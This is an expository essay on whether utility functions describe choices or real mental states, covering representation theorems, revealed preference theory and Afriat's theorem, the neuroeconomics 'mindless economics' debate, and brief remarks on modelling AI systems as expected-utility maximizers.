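# Mentalist and behaviorist interpretations of utility, in economics and in arguments about AI

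## What a utility function is and what the theorems prove

A utility function assigns numbers to options or outcomes, with higher numbers for those an agent prefers. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. If it always takes the available option with the highest number, economists and decision theorists say it maximizes utility. This description is standard in consumer economics and the philosophy of rational choice, and writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict what very capable systems would do. People who use it disagree about what it means. "This agent maximizes utility" could mean that the agent's choices fit a certain pattern, or it could describe something inside the agent that produces those choices.

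Pascal thought a gambler should maximize money, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, partly because a given sum matters less to someone who already has a lot. Bentham and Mill then identified utility with pleasure and the absence of pain, which made it a psychological quantity. This view fits badly with altruism, because if rationality means maximizing one's own pleasure, nobody could rationally give some up for another person's sake. Twentieth-century theorists instead constructed utility from preferences, and the disagreement about its meaning largely grew out of that construction.

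### Preference and ordinal utility

A preference is a ranking of one option against another. The formal theory usually starts from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. It strictly prefers A to B if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. These definitions don't specify what ranking an option means. Thoma gives two common interpretations, one on which the agent is disposed to choose A when both are available, and one on which it judges A to be at least as worthy of choice as B.

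A choice function takes each set of available options and returns the option, or options, that the agent would pick from it. Suppose someone picks a pear whenever there is one, and otherwise picks an apple over a plum. The only ordering that accounts for these choices is pear, apple, plum. The philosophers Dietrich and List (2016) note in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that, for well-behaved choices without risk, exactly one preference ordering matches the choice function. In such cases, an economist might therefore treat the ordering and the choices as the same thing.

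The theorems depend mainly on two conditions on preferences. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity means that if it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it also weakly prefers A to C. How plausible completeness is depends on what preferences are. If they are only dispositions to choose, completeness holds more or less automatically, because an agent facing two options has to end up with one of them. If they are judgments, completeness is much less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone might have no view on this comparison, which is different from being indifferent.

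If the set of options is finite, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. A function u represents the preferences if u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when the agent weakly prefers A to B. To construct u from complete and transitive preferences, we rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and then number the places. Any numbers in the right order will do, so three options ranked from best to worst could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 1,000, 2 and −40. Economists call this ordinal utility because only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

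### Lotteries and the four axioms

Comparing gambles requires utilities that show how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

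The mathematician John von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), obtained that information from preferences over lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + … + pₙ × u(Oₙ)

Thoma illustrates the formula with the decision whether to spend a year living on a boat. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living on it has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so going has the higher expected utility.

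The theorem does not assume that anyone performs this calculation. It starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, carry over from before. A third, continuity, requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that it finds exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome so terrible that the agent would accept no chance of it, however small, for a modest gain. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

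The last axiom is independence. If an agent weakly prefers A to B, it must also weakly prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. The chance of C is the same in both lotteries, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. Theorems of this kind, called representation theorems, show that preferences or choices that meet certain axioms can be described as maximizing some function.

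Whether real agents meet the axioms is a separate matter. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample, in which people first choose between these two options:

- $2,400 for certain
- a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing

Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Replacing the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options contain with a 66% chance of nothing leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people then choose the chance of $2,500. No utility function over these amounts fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Some theorists conclude that such people are irrational, others that the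 independence axiom is too strong. A common defense of the axioms is that an agent violating them would accept a series of trades ending in a sure loss.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. We can choose the zero point and unit freely, so let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the agent is indifferent between the lottery and B, u(B) must also be 0.7.

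The table compares this function with two others made from it. The bottom row gives the lottery's average under each.

| | u | 10u + 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 70% A, 30% C | 0.7 | 12 | 0.7 |

Under 10u + 5 the lottery and B still tie, at 12. Every other comparison also comes out the same, because multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to every average. Squaring the utilities keeps A above B and B above C, so u² is a valid ordinal utility function for the three outcomes. But it gives the lottery an expected utility of 0.7 and B a utility of only 0.49, which describes an agent that would strictly prefer the lottery. If offered B or a 60% chance of A (and otherwise C), the original agent would keep B, since 0.7 is more than 0.6, while an agent with the squared utilities would take the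 gamble, since 0.6 is more than 0.49.

So the theorem fixes utility only up to a positive linear transformation, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. For example, the gap between A and B is three sevenths of the gap between B and C under both u and 10u + 5. Ratios of the utilities themselves can change, so it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. The theorem also provides no way to compare utilities between agents. Two people could share every preference in this example even if A would delight one of them and be merely the least bad option for the other.

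### Where the probabilities come from

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, the probabilities are given as part of each lottery's description, as they are for a roulette wheel. Most decisions do not come with given probabilities. A prospective sailor is not told the probability that the boat is seaworthy, so she has to rely on her own degree of belief.

The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this case in 1954. He replaced lotteries with acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might turn out to be (a "state"). From preferences over acts he derived both a utility function and a probability function. For example, someone might be offered a choice between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers to stake the prize on heads, and does not care about the coin for its own sake, she must think heads more likely. Savage proved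 that preferences satisfying his six axioms determine a single probability function over states and a utility function that is unique up to the same rescaling as before. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state.

Savage's result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform. Thoma gives the example of an act that would bring her great happiness even if the apocalypse came tomorrow. Savage's theorem also extends the question of interpretation to beliefs, because it represents beliefs as well as desires by functions derived from preferences.

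### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems prove that a function exists, but not that anything in the agent corresponds to it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that being able to represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make the machine a human teller.

Meacham and Weisberg also describe a case in which the utility function derived from a person's preferences doesn't match his desires. Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while leaving his preferences between actions unchanged. He is now confident that one action would endanger Irene Adler, and he attaches high utility to endangering her. Yet he still prefers, and takes, the action that keeps her safe. Applied to his preferences, the theorem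 returns the utilities he had before the blow. One could object that desires and preferences are too closely connected for any mind to be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this connection is an extra assumption that needs an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the missing premise the "Reality Condition", the condition that if a person can be represented as having certain degrees of belief and preferring acts with higher expected utility, then she really does.

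The worked example also has a rival representation. In it, the agent has the squared utilities 1, 0.49 and 0, and evaluates a lottery by averaging the square roots of the utilities and then squaring the result. The lottery between A and C has a value of 0.49, the same as B, and every other comparison is the same as under u. This agent makes exactly the same choices as one that maximizes the expectation of u, but it has different utilities and combines them by a different rule. The axioms don't determine which description is true of the agent, or whether either is.

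### Three readings

On the behaviorist reading, preferences and utilities are only descriptions of choices or of dispositions to choose. If an economist's records show that a household buys tea whenever it could have bought coffee instead, saying that tea has the higher utility for this household just summarizes the records. The economist Paul Samuelson gave this approach its classic form. So on this reading, someone who chooses as Allais described has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over those sums of money, because none fits her choices.

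The mentalist reading treats preferences and utilities as real states of the agent that help cause its choices. Dietrich and List give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office does not. If he had believed the office had coffee, the same preference might have kept him there. For a mentalist, Allais's chooser can have definite desires but fail to maximize their expectation.

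A mentalist can hold that the numbers only measure Franz's preferences, as degrees measure temperature. The stronger claim, that an agent stores utilities and computes with them, can be called the explicit-representation reading. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) describes an AI system that would fit this reading. It would have an explicit utility function and explicit degrees of belief, calculate the expected utility of each available act, and choose the act with the highest. There is a fact about whether such a system's memory holds 1, 0.7 and 0 or 15, 12 and 5, although it would make the same choices in both cases.

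Bales works with a weaker claim, that an advanced AI will act as if it did all this, because that is enough to predict its behavior. A behaviorist denies that there is anything more to utility than the pattern of choices, but someone using an as-if model can leave that question open. Bales says explicitly that he is not committing himself to behaviorism. If the agent in the worked example were an AI system, the model would predict that it gives up B for an 80% chance of A, whether or not anything inside it ranks A above B.

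## Revealed preference: utility as a summary of choices

The behaviorist reading grew out of a measurement problem. Economists such as Marshall, Walras and Edgeworth treated utility as a quantity that someone with enough facts could in principle measure. Vilfredo Pareto argued that no facts about a person's conduct would be enough to measure it. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, Hicks and Allen (1934) thought this was probably as important as any of Pareto's other contributions.

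Pareto's argument relies on the fact that a ranking of goods fixes only an ordinal utility function. Hicks and Allen remark that nothing in a person's behavior could give us reason to choose one correctly ordered series of numbers over another. But if utility is an amount of pleasure, one series could be right and the others wrong, and we could never tell which from the person's purchases.

### Demand theory without measurable utility

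Economists could accept this result only if they could explain demand without marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good, which the older theory relied on. Suppose a shopper's utility is her kilos of rice multiplied by her kilos of beans. With 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, her marginal utility is 4 for rice and 2 for beans. Squaring the utility function leaves her preferences unchanged but changes the marginal utilities to 64 and 32.

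The ratio between them is 2 to 1 in both cases, which in terms of preferences alone means that she would need about two grams of beans to make up for losing one gram of rice. Hicks and Allen called this ratio the marginal rate of substitution and showed that it is enough for demand theory. If rice costs three times as much as beans, she gains by buying a little less rice, because each gram she gives up pays for three grams of beans and she needs only two. She stops adjusting when her rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices.

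Some older concepts did not survive the change. Pareto and Edgeworth had called two goods complementary if having more of one raised the marginal utility of the other. Rice and beans pass this test when utility is the quantity of rice times the quantity of beans. If we take the logarithm of that function, the ranking of bundles stays the same, but extra beans no longer affect the marginal utility of rice. So whether the goods counted as complementary depended on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent the ranking.

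### Samuelson's condition on purchases

Paul Samuelson thought this reform had stopped halfway. Even the most modern analysis, he wrote in a 1938 paper, "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept." Hicks and Allen assumed that the more rice a person has already exchanged for beans, the more beans she needs to make up for the next gram of rice. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except that it leads to plausible demand. People who distrusted introspection about utility had no better reason to trust it about rates of substitution.

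Samuelson proposed to start from purchases instead. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists now say she has revealed a preference for the first. More generally, a revealed preference is one we ascribe to an agent based on what it chooses when other options are available. His condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out pairs of purchases that reveal opposite preferences.

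Suppose a shop's records show these two purchases by the same customer:

| Price per kilo (rice, beans) | Kilos bought (rice, beans) | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $2 | 2, 4 | $10 | $8 |
| $2, $1 | 4, 2 | $10 | $8 |

On the first occasion she could have bought the second bundle and spent the remaining $2 on extra rice and beans. If she always likes having more of both goods, a utility function that fits her choice must therefore give the bean-heavy bundle a strictly higher number than the rice-heavy one. By the same reasoning, the second purchase requires a strictly higher number for the rice-heavy bundle, so no utility function can fit both purchases.

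If she instead buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans when rice is cheap, and the reverse when beans are cheap, the conflict disappears. Each purchase costs $8, and the other bundle would have cost $10. She could not afford the alternative on either occasion, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles.

Comparing purchases two at a time is not always enough. Suppose cooking oil is a third good. Bundle A is 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans, bundle B is 1 kilo of beans and 2 of oil, and bundle C is 2 kilos of rice and 1 of oil.

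| Price per kilo (rice, beans, oil) | Bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4, $2, $1 | A | $8 | $4 | $9 |
| $1, $4, $2 | B | $9 | $8 | $4 |
| $2, $1, $4 | C | $4 | $9 | $8 |

The customer reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. No two of these purchases contradict each other, so they satisfy Samuelson's condition, but no utility function fits all three. This cannot happen with only two goods, as Rose first stated formally in 1958, according to *Transitivity of preferences*.

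In 1950 Houthakker strengthened the condition to rule out cycles of any length, and showed that the stronger condition implies that a utility function exists. The mathematician Jean Ville had already proved this in a single page, as *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory* recounts, but economists largely overlooked his proof. The restrictions that economists had derived from preferences now followed from conditions on purchases alone.

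### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result concerns a demand function, which specifies what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, but real records contain a limited number of purchases. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967), Afriat found the exact condition for such records to fit a utility function.

A utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits every possible record of purchases, because whatever the customer buys is then as good as anything else. Asking whether some function fits the records is therefore trivial unless the functions are restricted. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, ask whether the records fit a function on which more is better. The condition is that the records contain no cycle of revealed preferences in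 which at least one bundle was strictly cheaper than the bundle bought instead of it. Afriat called this cyclical consistency, and economists now use Hal Varian's name for it, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function gives each purchased bundle at least as high a number as every other bundle the customer could then afford.

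The proof also provides a way to construct the function. Each purchase t receives a utility level uₜ and a positive rate λₜ for converting dollars into utility. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, we can choose these numbers so that the following function fits them:

U(x) = the lowest value, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t)

For the two swapped purchases, we can set both utility levels to 8 and both rates to 1. The formula then makes a bundle's utility equal to its cost at whichever of the two sets of prices makes it cheaper. Both purchased bundles have a utility of 8, and anything else the customer could have bought for $8 has a utility of at most 8, so the function fits both purchases.

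But rice times beans, the function from the earlier example, also fits the two purchases, and the two functions give different predictions for her next one. If rice costs $1 a kilo, beans cost $3 and she has $12 to spend, rice times beans predicts that she will buy 6 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, while the constructed function predicts 12 kilos of rice and no beans. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes running such tests on language models and also points out that many utility functions may fit the same finite data.

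Passing the test can also be easy. A single purchase always passes, because there is no other purchase for it to conflict with. We can restate an example from Dziewulski and colleagues with a fair coin. A ticket that pays $10 on heads costs $2, a ticket that pays $10 on tails costs $1, and someone with $2 buys the heads ticket. She could have bought two tails tickets instead and had the same chance of winning twice as much. Her choice satisfies the axiom, but someone who wanted more money and knew the coin was fair would not have made it. To test whether someone maximizes expected utility, economists need stricter conditions than Afriat's.

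### How far from consistent

Actual purchase records often fail the test. Because the test treats small and large violations alike, Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly the records fail. For this index, a chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a given fraction of the amount spent. The index is the upper limit of the fractions at which the conflicts disappear.

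In the original pair of purchases, the customer spent $10 each time and passed up a bundle costing $8. If e is 0.9, bundles costing up to $9 still count, so the conflict remains. At 0.8 the limit is $8, exactly the cost of the other bundle, and a utility function can fit the choices by giving both bundles the same utility. The index is therefore 0.8. For the three-purchase cycle with cooking oil it is 0.5, because the customer could have bought the rejected bundle for half of what she spent.

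Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the many empirical papers that describe a customer with an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of her money. Waste presupposes some goal that she could have reached more cheaply, and that goal cannot be the utility she was maximizing, since no utility function fits her choices.

He also gives an example with an index of 0.8 in which a consumer spends 2 units of money over two periods. If she bought each period's bundle at the other period's prices, she would spend 1.3 units, or 35% less. The index depends only on the weaker of the two conflicting comparisons, so it does not reflect the size of the other.

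Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful interpretation, which Echenique accepts. On this interpretation, the customer's index of 0.8 means two things. First, under at least one utility function, she could never have saved more than 20% and still reached the same utility. Rice times beans is one such function, since both of her bundles have a utility of 8 and the cheapest way to reach 8 costs $8 at either set of prices. Second, under every utility function that assigns higher utility to more of both goods, she overspent at least once. On the day she paid $10 for the bundle she ranks lower, she could have bought the other one for $8. If she ranks them equally, she overspent both times.

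Echenique also objects to using the index to compare how rational people are. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of preferences, a "Jekyll" set and a "Hyde" set. Alice shops with the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice is more stable, but both have an index of 0.8. A mentalist can say that the index doesn't reflect a difference in what causes their choices. A strict behaviorist would have to describe the difference using only the purchase records. This is possible here, because nine of Alice's ten purchases fit a single ordering and only five of Bob's do, but the index summarizes the same records without capturing that difference.

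### From eliminating utility to constructing it

Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, but the research he started eventually produced methods for building utility functions, as Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Beck describes how economists now choose a family of utility functions, estimate the one that best fits observed choices, and use it to predict choices among new options.

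Samuelson's objection does not apply to these utilities, because nobody needs to suppose that they measure pleasure. But the rice and beans example shows that a fitted function is more than a summary of past choices. Two functions matched every recorded purchase but gave different predictions at new prices. To say that one of them is right, a behaviorist has to appeal to the customer's dispositions, meaning what she would do at those prices, as well as to her record.

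A good fit also doesn't show how she chooses. Polisson and Quah prove that, for well-behaved utility functions, purchases are consistent with getting the most utility from a budget exactly when they are consistent with reaching a target level of utility at the lowest cost. The customer who made the swapped purchases would have the same receipts whether she looked for the best bundle $8 would buy or decided how well she wanted to eat and looked for the cheapest way to do it.

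### A research program and two theses

Economists and philosophers use "revealed preference" for the research program that runs from Samuelson through Houthakker to Afriat, and also for two philosophical theses. Someone can use the program's methods without accepting either thesis.

The evidential thesis is that economists should use only choices as evidence. On this view, the shop's records can count for or against a theory of demand, but a customer's explanation of why she bought beans or a scan of her brain cannot. Dietrich and List see no good reason to decide in advance what can count as evidence in a science, though they grant that someone could stipulate the restriction to mark where economics stops and psychology begins.

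According to the ontological thesis, the preferences in economic models are just patterns in choices. This is the behaviorist reading, limited to economics. Beck notes that an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something in her mind. She only denies that "preference" has that meaning in her professional work.

The evidential thesis does not by itself imply the ontological one. Even if economists may look only at choices, their theories can be about something else. Dietrich and List, who call the first thesis epistemological, argue that inferring the second from it confuses a theory's evidence with its content. An archaeologist digs up pots and pans, but her theory is about how the people who used them lived. Getting from "we can observe only choices" to "there are only choices" requires the further premise that whatever we cannot observe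 does not exist. Scientists don't accept this premise elsewhere. They believe in electrons, although in a cloud chamber they observe only the trails of droplets that electrons leave. The phrase "revealed preference" also suggests that choices are evidence of something else.

An economist can therefore accept the evidential thesis and still be a mentalist. She would treat the shop's records as her only evidence, and the customer's preferences as states that helped cause the purchases. The ontological thesis does not imply the evidential one either. If a preference is a disposition to choose, a customer's survey answers may be good evidence of it, even though they are not purchases. In their 2008 defense of "mindless economics," the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold both that only choices are evidence and that a theory's content consists only of its implications for choices.

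If preferences are patterns in choices, the receipts of the customer whose purchases conflicted show no consistent preference between the two bundles, and there is nothing further to ask about what she preferred. A mentalist with the same receipts can suppose that she preferred the rice-heavy bundle all along and misread a price tag on the first day, or that her tastes changed between the two purchases. On the mentalist reading, either may have happened, even though the receipts cannot show which.

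## The dispute over "mindless economics"

An economist who wants to know whether the customer misread a price tag could look beyond the receipts and ask the customer, track her eyes as she reads the tag, or scan her brain as she chooses. By the early 2000s researchers were using all three methods to study economic choices, and some of them called the new field neuroeconomics.

Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made the best-known case for using neuroscience in economics in *Neuroeconomics: How Neuroscience Can Inform Economics* (2005). The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and they thought neuroscience was proving him wrong. They distinguished an incremental approach, which adds variables and precision to existing models of choice, from a radical one, which would rebuild the models around what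 we know about the brain. They also compared the mind to a firm. Economists once treated firms as black boxes that turn labor and capital into output, and later learned a great deal by studying the contracts inside them.

### Gul and Pesendorfer's argument

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005; in print 2008) replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that evidence about the brain has no bearing on whether an economic model is correct. They objected to using neuroscience to reject standard models, but not to borrowing ideas from psychology. In a passage reproduced on the blog Noahpinion (2015), they write that economists commonly use psychology as inspiration and take account of experiments on behavior.

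Camerer and his coauthors wrote that immediate fear drives much risk-averse behavior, and that fear seems largely traceable to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, the slides for a talk, Gul and Pesendorfer put this claim next to a textbook definition, on which a person is risk averse if and only if her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is concave. Each extra dollar then adds less utility than the one before, so she would take $50 over a coin toss for $100. Gul and Pesendorfer say that which statement is more true depends on the discipline. Economists and neuroscientists use the same term for different things, connect it to different observations and ask different questions about it. A discovery about the amygdala might explain why she avoids the coin toss, but it could not show that her utility function isn't concave.

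The general principle is hard to dispute. A commentary at Econlib (2006) gives the example of someone claiming that a study of cats disproves a theorem about prime numbers. But it also complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

Dietrich and List find three claims about economic science in Gul and Pesendorfer's paper: that only choices are evidence, that a theory's content consists only of its implications for choices, and that a theory should take the form of a representation of choices, ideally as the maximization of some function.

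These rules still allow theories about psychological matters. The slides present David Kreps's 1979 theory of preference for flexibility as an example to follow. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of winning a lottery and will decide after the draw whether to buy an expensive car. Buying it has utility 10 if she wins and −10 if she loses, and not buying it has utility 0. Committing now to either choice has an expected utility of 0. Keeping both options open has an expected utility of 5, so she would give up something to avoid committing herself.

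Kreps extended this idea to people who are unsure what they will want later, for reasons that an observer may be unable to identify. He proved that preferences between sets of options fit a model of such people if and only if they meet two conditions. Adding options never makes a set worse, and options that bring no benefit when added to a set also bring none when added to a larger set that contains it. An economist can test both conditions by watching which sets people choose, without asking them how uncertain they feel.

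Gul and Pesendorfer apply the same standard to a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, with a more controversial result. In this theory, people compare each option with a reference point, which is the option they end up choosing, and dislike losses relative to it. Suppose someone can take home a mug or a pen. Whichever she has settled on, the other does not make up for losing it, so she could end up with either. The same might be true of the pen and a mug with a dollar in it. But she would never take the empty mug over the mug with the dollar. If we describe her as indifferent whenever she could end up with either option, she is indifferent between the pen and each mug but strictly prefers the mug with the dollar to the empty one, so her preferences are complete but not transitive.

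The slides state the general result that Kőszegi and Rabin's theory allows exactly the choices that some complete but possibly intransitive preference relation would produce. If a theory's content is just its implications for choices, then Kőszegi and Rabin have only dropped transitivity. They would reply that this misses the point, because they regard the feeling of losing the mug as a real experience. They also think people may give this feeling too much weight because they forget how quickly it will pass. That claim could be true of one person and false of another who makes the same choices, so by Gul and Pesendorfer's standard it adds nothing to the economic theory.

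### Camerer's reply

In *The case for mindful economics*, written for the same volume, Camerer says that a definition of economics that excludes everything except choices is not open to debate. He prefers to define economics as the study of what influences economic choices. On this definition, brain data are relevant if they help to predict or explain those choices.

He also accuses Gul and Pesendorfer of a factual mistake. They had written that Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec "have no example of observing a choice parameter" through brain imaging. But Hsu, Camerer and three colleagues had already studied ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet when the probabilities are unknown. They estimated a parameter for each person's aversion from choices for money and compared it with activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. People with less aversion had less activity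 there. They extrapolated this relationship to patients whose brain damage left the region inactive, and predicted a value of 0.85 for the parameter. The patients' own choices later gave an estimate of 0.82.

The two numbers are strikingly close, although it is hard to say how much this proves without knowing the margin of error on each. The result supports Camerer's claim that brain data can help predict choices. It is weaker evidence against Gul and Pesendorfer's main argument, because the parameter came from a model of choice and the researchers checked it against choices. They could have offered the gambles to the patients without scanning anyone. Camerer accepts this, but says that nobody in the long history of research on ambiguity had thought of doing so until the scans showed activity in that region.

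Some of Camerer's other examples concern theories that are hard to tell apart by choices alone. In one experiment, a sender had private information and could mislead another player about it. Inexperienced senders in such games tend to be more honest than game theory predicts, perhaps because they feel guilty about lying or because it is hard to work out how much to lie. Wang, Spezio and Camerer recorded where senders looked and how much their pupils dilated, which is a sign of arousal and mental effort. If guilt were the explanation, senders should both look at the other player's payoffs and have dilated pupils when they deceive. The researchers tentatively concluded that difficulty was the better explanation. Camerer grants that a long series of experiments on choices could also separate the two theories, but measuring pupils costs almost nothing extra.

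The two sides also disagree about whether economists need psychological vocabulary. American tourists in London often look left before crossing the street and step in front of a car coming from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that a "subjective constraint" may prevent the tourist from following the strategy of crossing only when no car is approaching. Camerer replies that looking right would be infeasible for someone in a neck brace, but not for an ordinary tourist. Psychologists call the tourist's error a Stroop mistake, after a task in which people asked to name the color of a word's ink read out the word instead. A practiced response comes out automatically unless the person makes an effort to stop it. People make fewer such mistakes with practice and more when they are tired or distracted, so Camerer predicts that tourists talking on cell phones will look the wrong way more often.

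An economist could describe a constraint that loosens with practice and tightens with distraction. She would still be using the language of standard economics, but she would have learned how the constraint works from psychologists. Gul and Pesendorfer accept psychology as inspiration in this way, but Camerer sees this reliance on psychology as a reason to use the psychologists' concept directly.

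The ultimatum game raises a similar issue. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Gul and Pesendorfer's slides include a 2003 newspaper report in which the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen says that people who refuse offers below $2 or $3 make "no economic sense." But utility theory does not require people to care only about money. If someone refuses $2, we can say she prefers getting nothing to accepting an unfair split.

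Two groups of researchers later used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, and people then accepted more of the low offers. We can also describe this in terms of preferences that depend on the state of the brain. Camerer accepts this description, but argues that nobody could work out which states matter without knowing some psychology and neuroscience.

### Bernheim's intermediate position

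Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, thinks that neuroeconomists have often overstated what their field offers economics, but that it could still make useful contributions. He describes the relationship between the two fields with a few functions. Let y be what someone chooses, x the conditions that economists usually study, such as prices, taxes, income and age, and ω everything else that affects the choice. An economist is interested in the relationship

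y = f(x, ω)

A neuroeconomist adds brain activity, z, and breaks this relationship into two steps:

z = Z(x, ω)

y = Y(z, x, ω)

Substituting the first of these into the second gives f(x, ω) = Y(Z(x, ω), x, ω). For a neuroeconomist, f is therefore a condensed description of what happens in the brain. But an economist who wants to know how a sales tax affects average spending can estimate this from data on taxes and spending, treating differences between people's brains as statistical noise. She needs to choose between two theories of the brain only if they imply different effects of the tax, and then she can test them with the same data. A complete model of the brain might also require so much detail about each person that it would be less useful for estimating the tax's effect than the original data.

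Bernheim also rejects the comparison with firms. He argues that economists began studying what happens inside firms because they study exchange between people, and much of that exchange happens inside firms, while none happens inside a mind. He doubts that economists missed much by not spending the last century on the physics and engineering behind production. He compares the problem to a Russian doll, since every explanation of a neural process will contain something unexplained, and asks whether good economics requires mastery of string theory.

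But the argument about the sales tax assumes that the economist has suitable data. Bernheim points out that such data are sometimes missing and rarely come from ideal conditions. Camerer gives the example of a new product, such as an unfamiliar gadget or a genetically engineered food. A regulator may have to forecast demand for it before anyone can buy it, and past purchases of other goods may be a poor guide. Even an imperfect understanding of how people choose could help in such cases. Bernheim wants neuroeconomists to identify specific economic questions they might help answer, instead of promising in general terms that understanding the brain will lead to better models.

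### Evidence that economists already use

Economists used more than choice data even before neuroscience came along. Camerer mentions Alan Blinder, who with colleagues used surveys to study why prices are sticky, and Alan Krueger, who used surveys of well-being. Both worked at Princeton, as did Gul and Pesendorfer. If these economists were wrong to use surveys, or weren't doing economics when they used them, then "standard economics" no longer describes what economists do.

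*How mindless is standard economics really?* makes the stronger argument that standard economics uses non-choice evidence in a meaningful way. A version built only on the theory of choice would be incomplete, because it would lack content that no general procedure for eliciting choices could reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that anything no choice could reveal was never part of the theory's content. But this answer assumes their own view of content, which is part of what the paper questions.

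### Four alleged errors

Dietrich and List argue that Gul and Pesendorfer's claims rest on four errors. One is the assumption that a science's evidence base is fixed. Physicists knew the Higgs boson only from theory before they detected it, if indirectly, and better microscopes have repeatedly changed what biologists can observe. Economists might likewise gain new evidence from what people say or from their brains. A defender could answer that Gul and Pesendorfer are proposing a division of labor between disciplines, not predicting what instruments will be able to measure. That position is coherent, but it makes the restriction on evidence a matter of convenience. If pupil measurements help to explain how people choose in games, an economist who ignores them needs a better reason than that they belong to another discipline.

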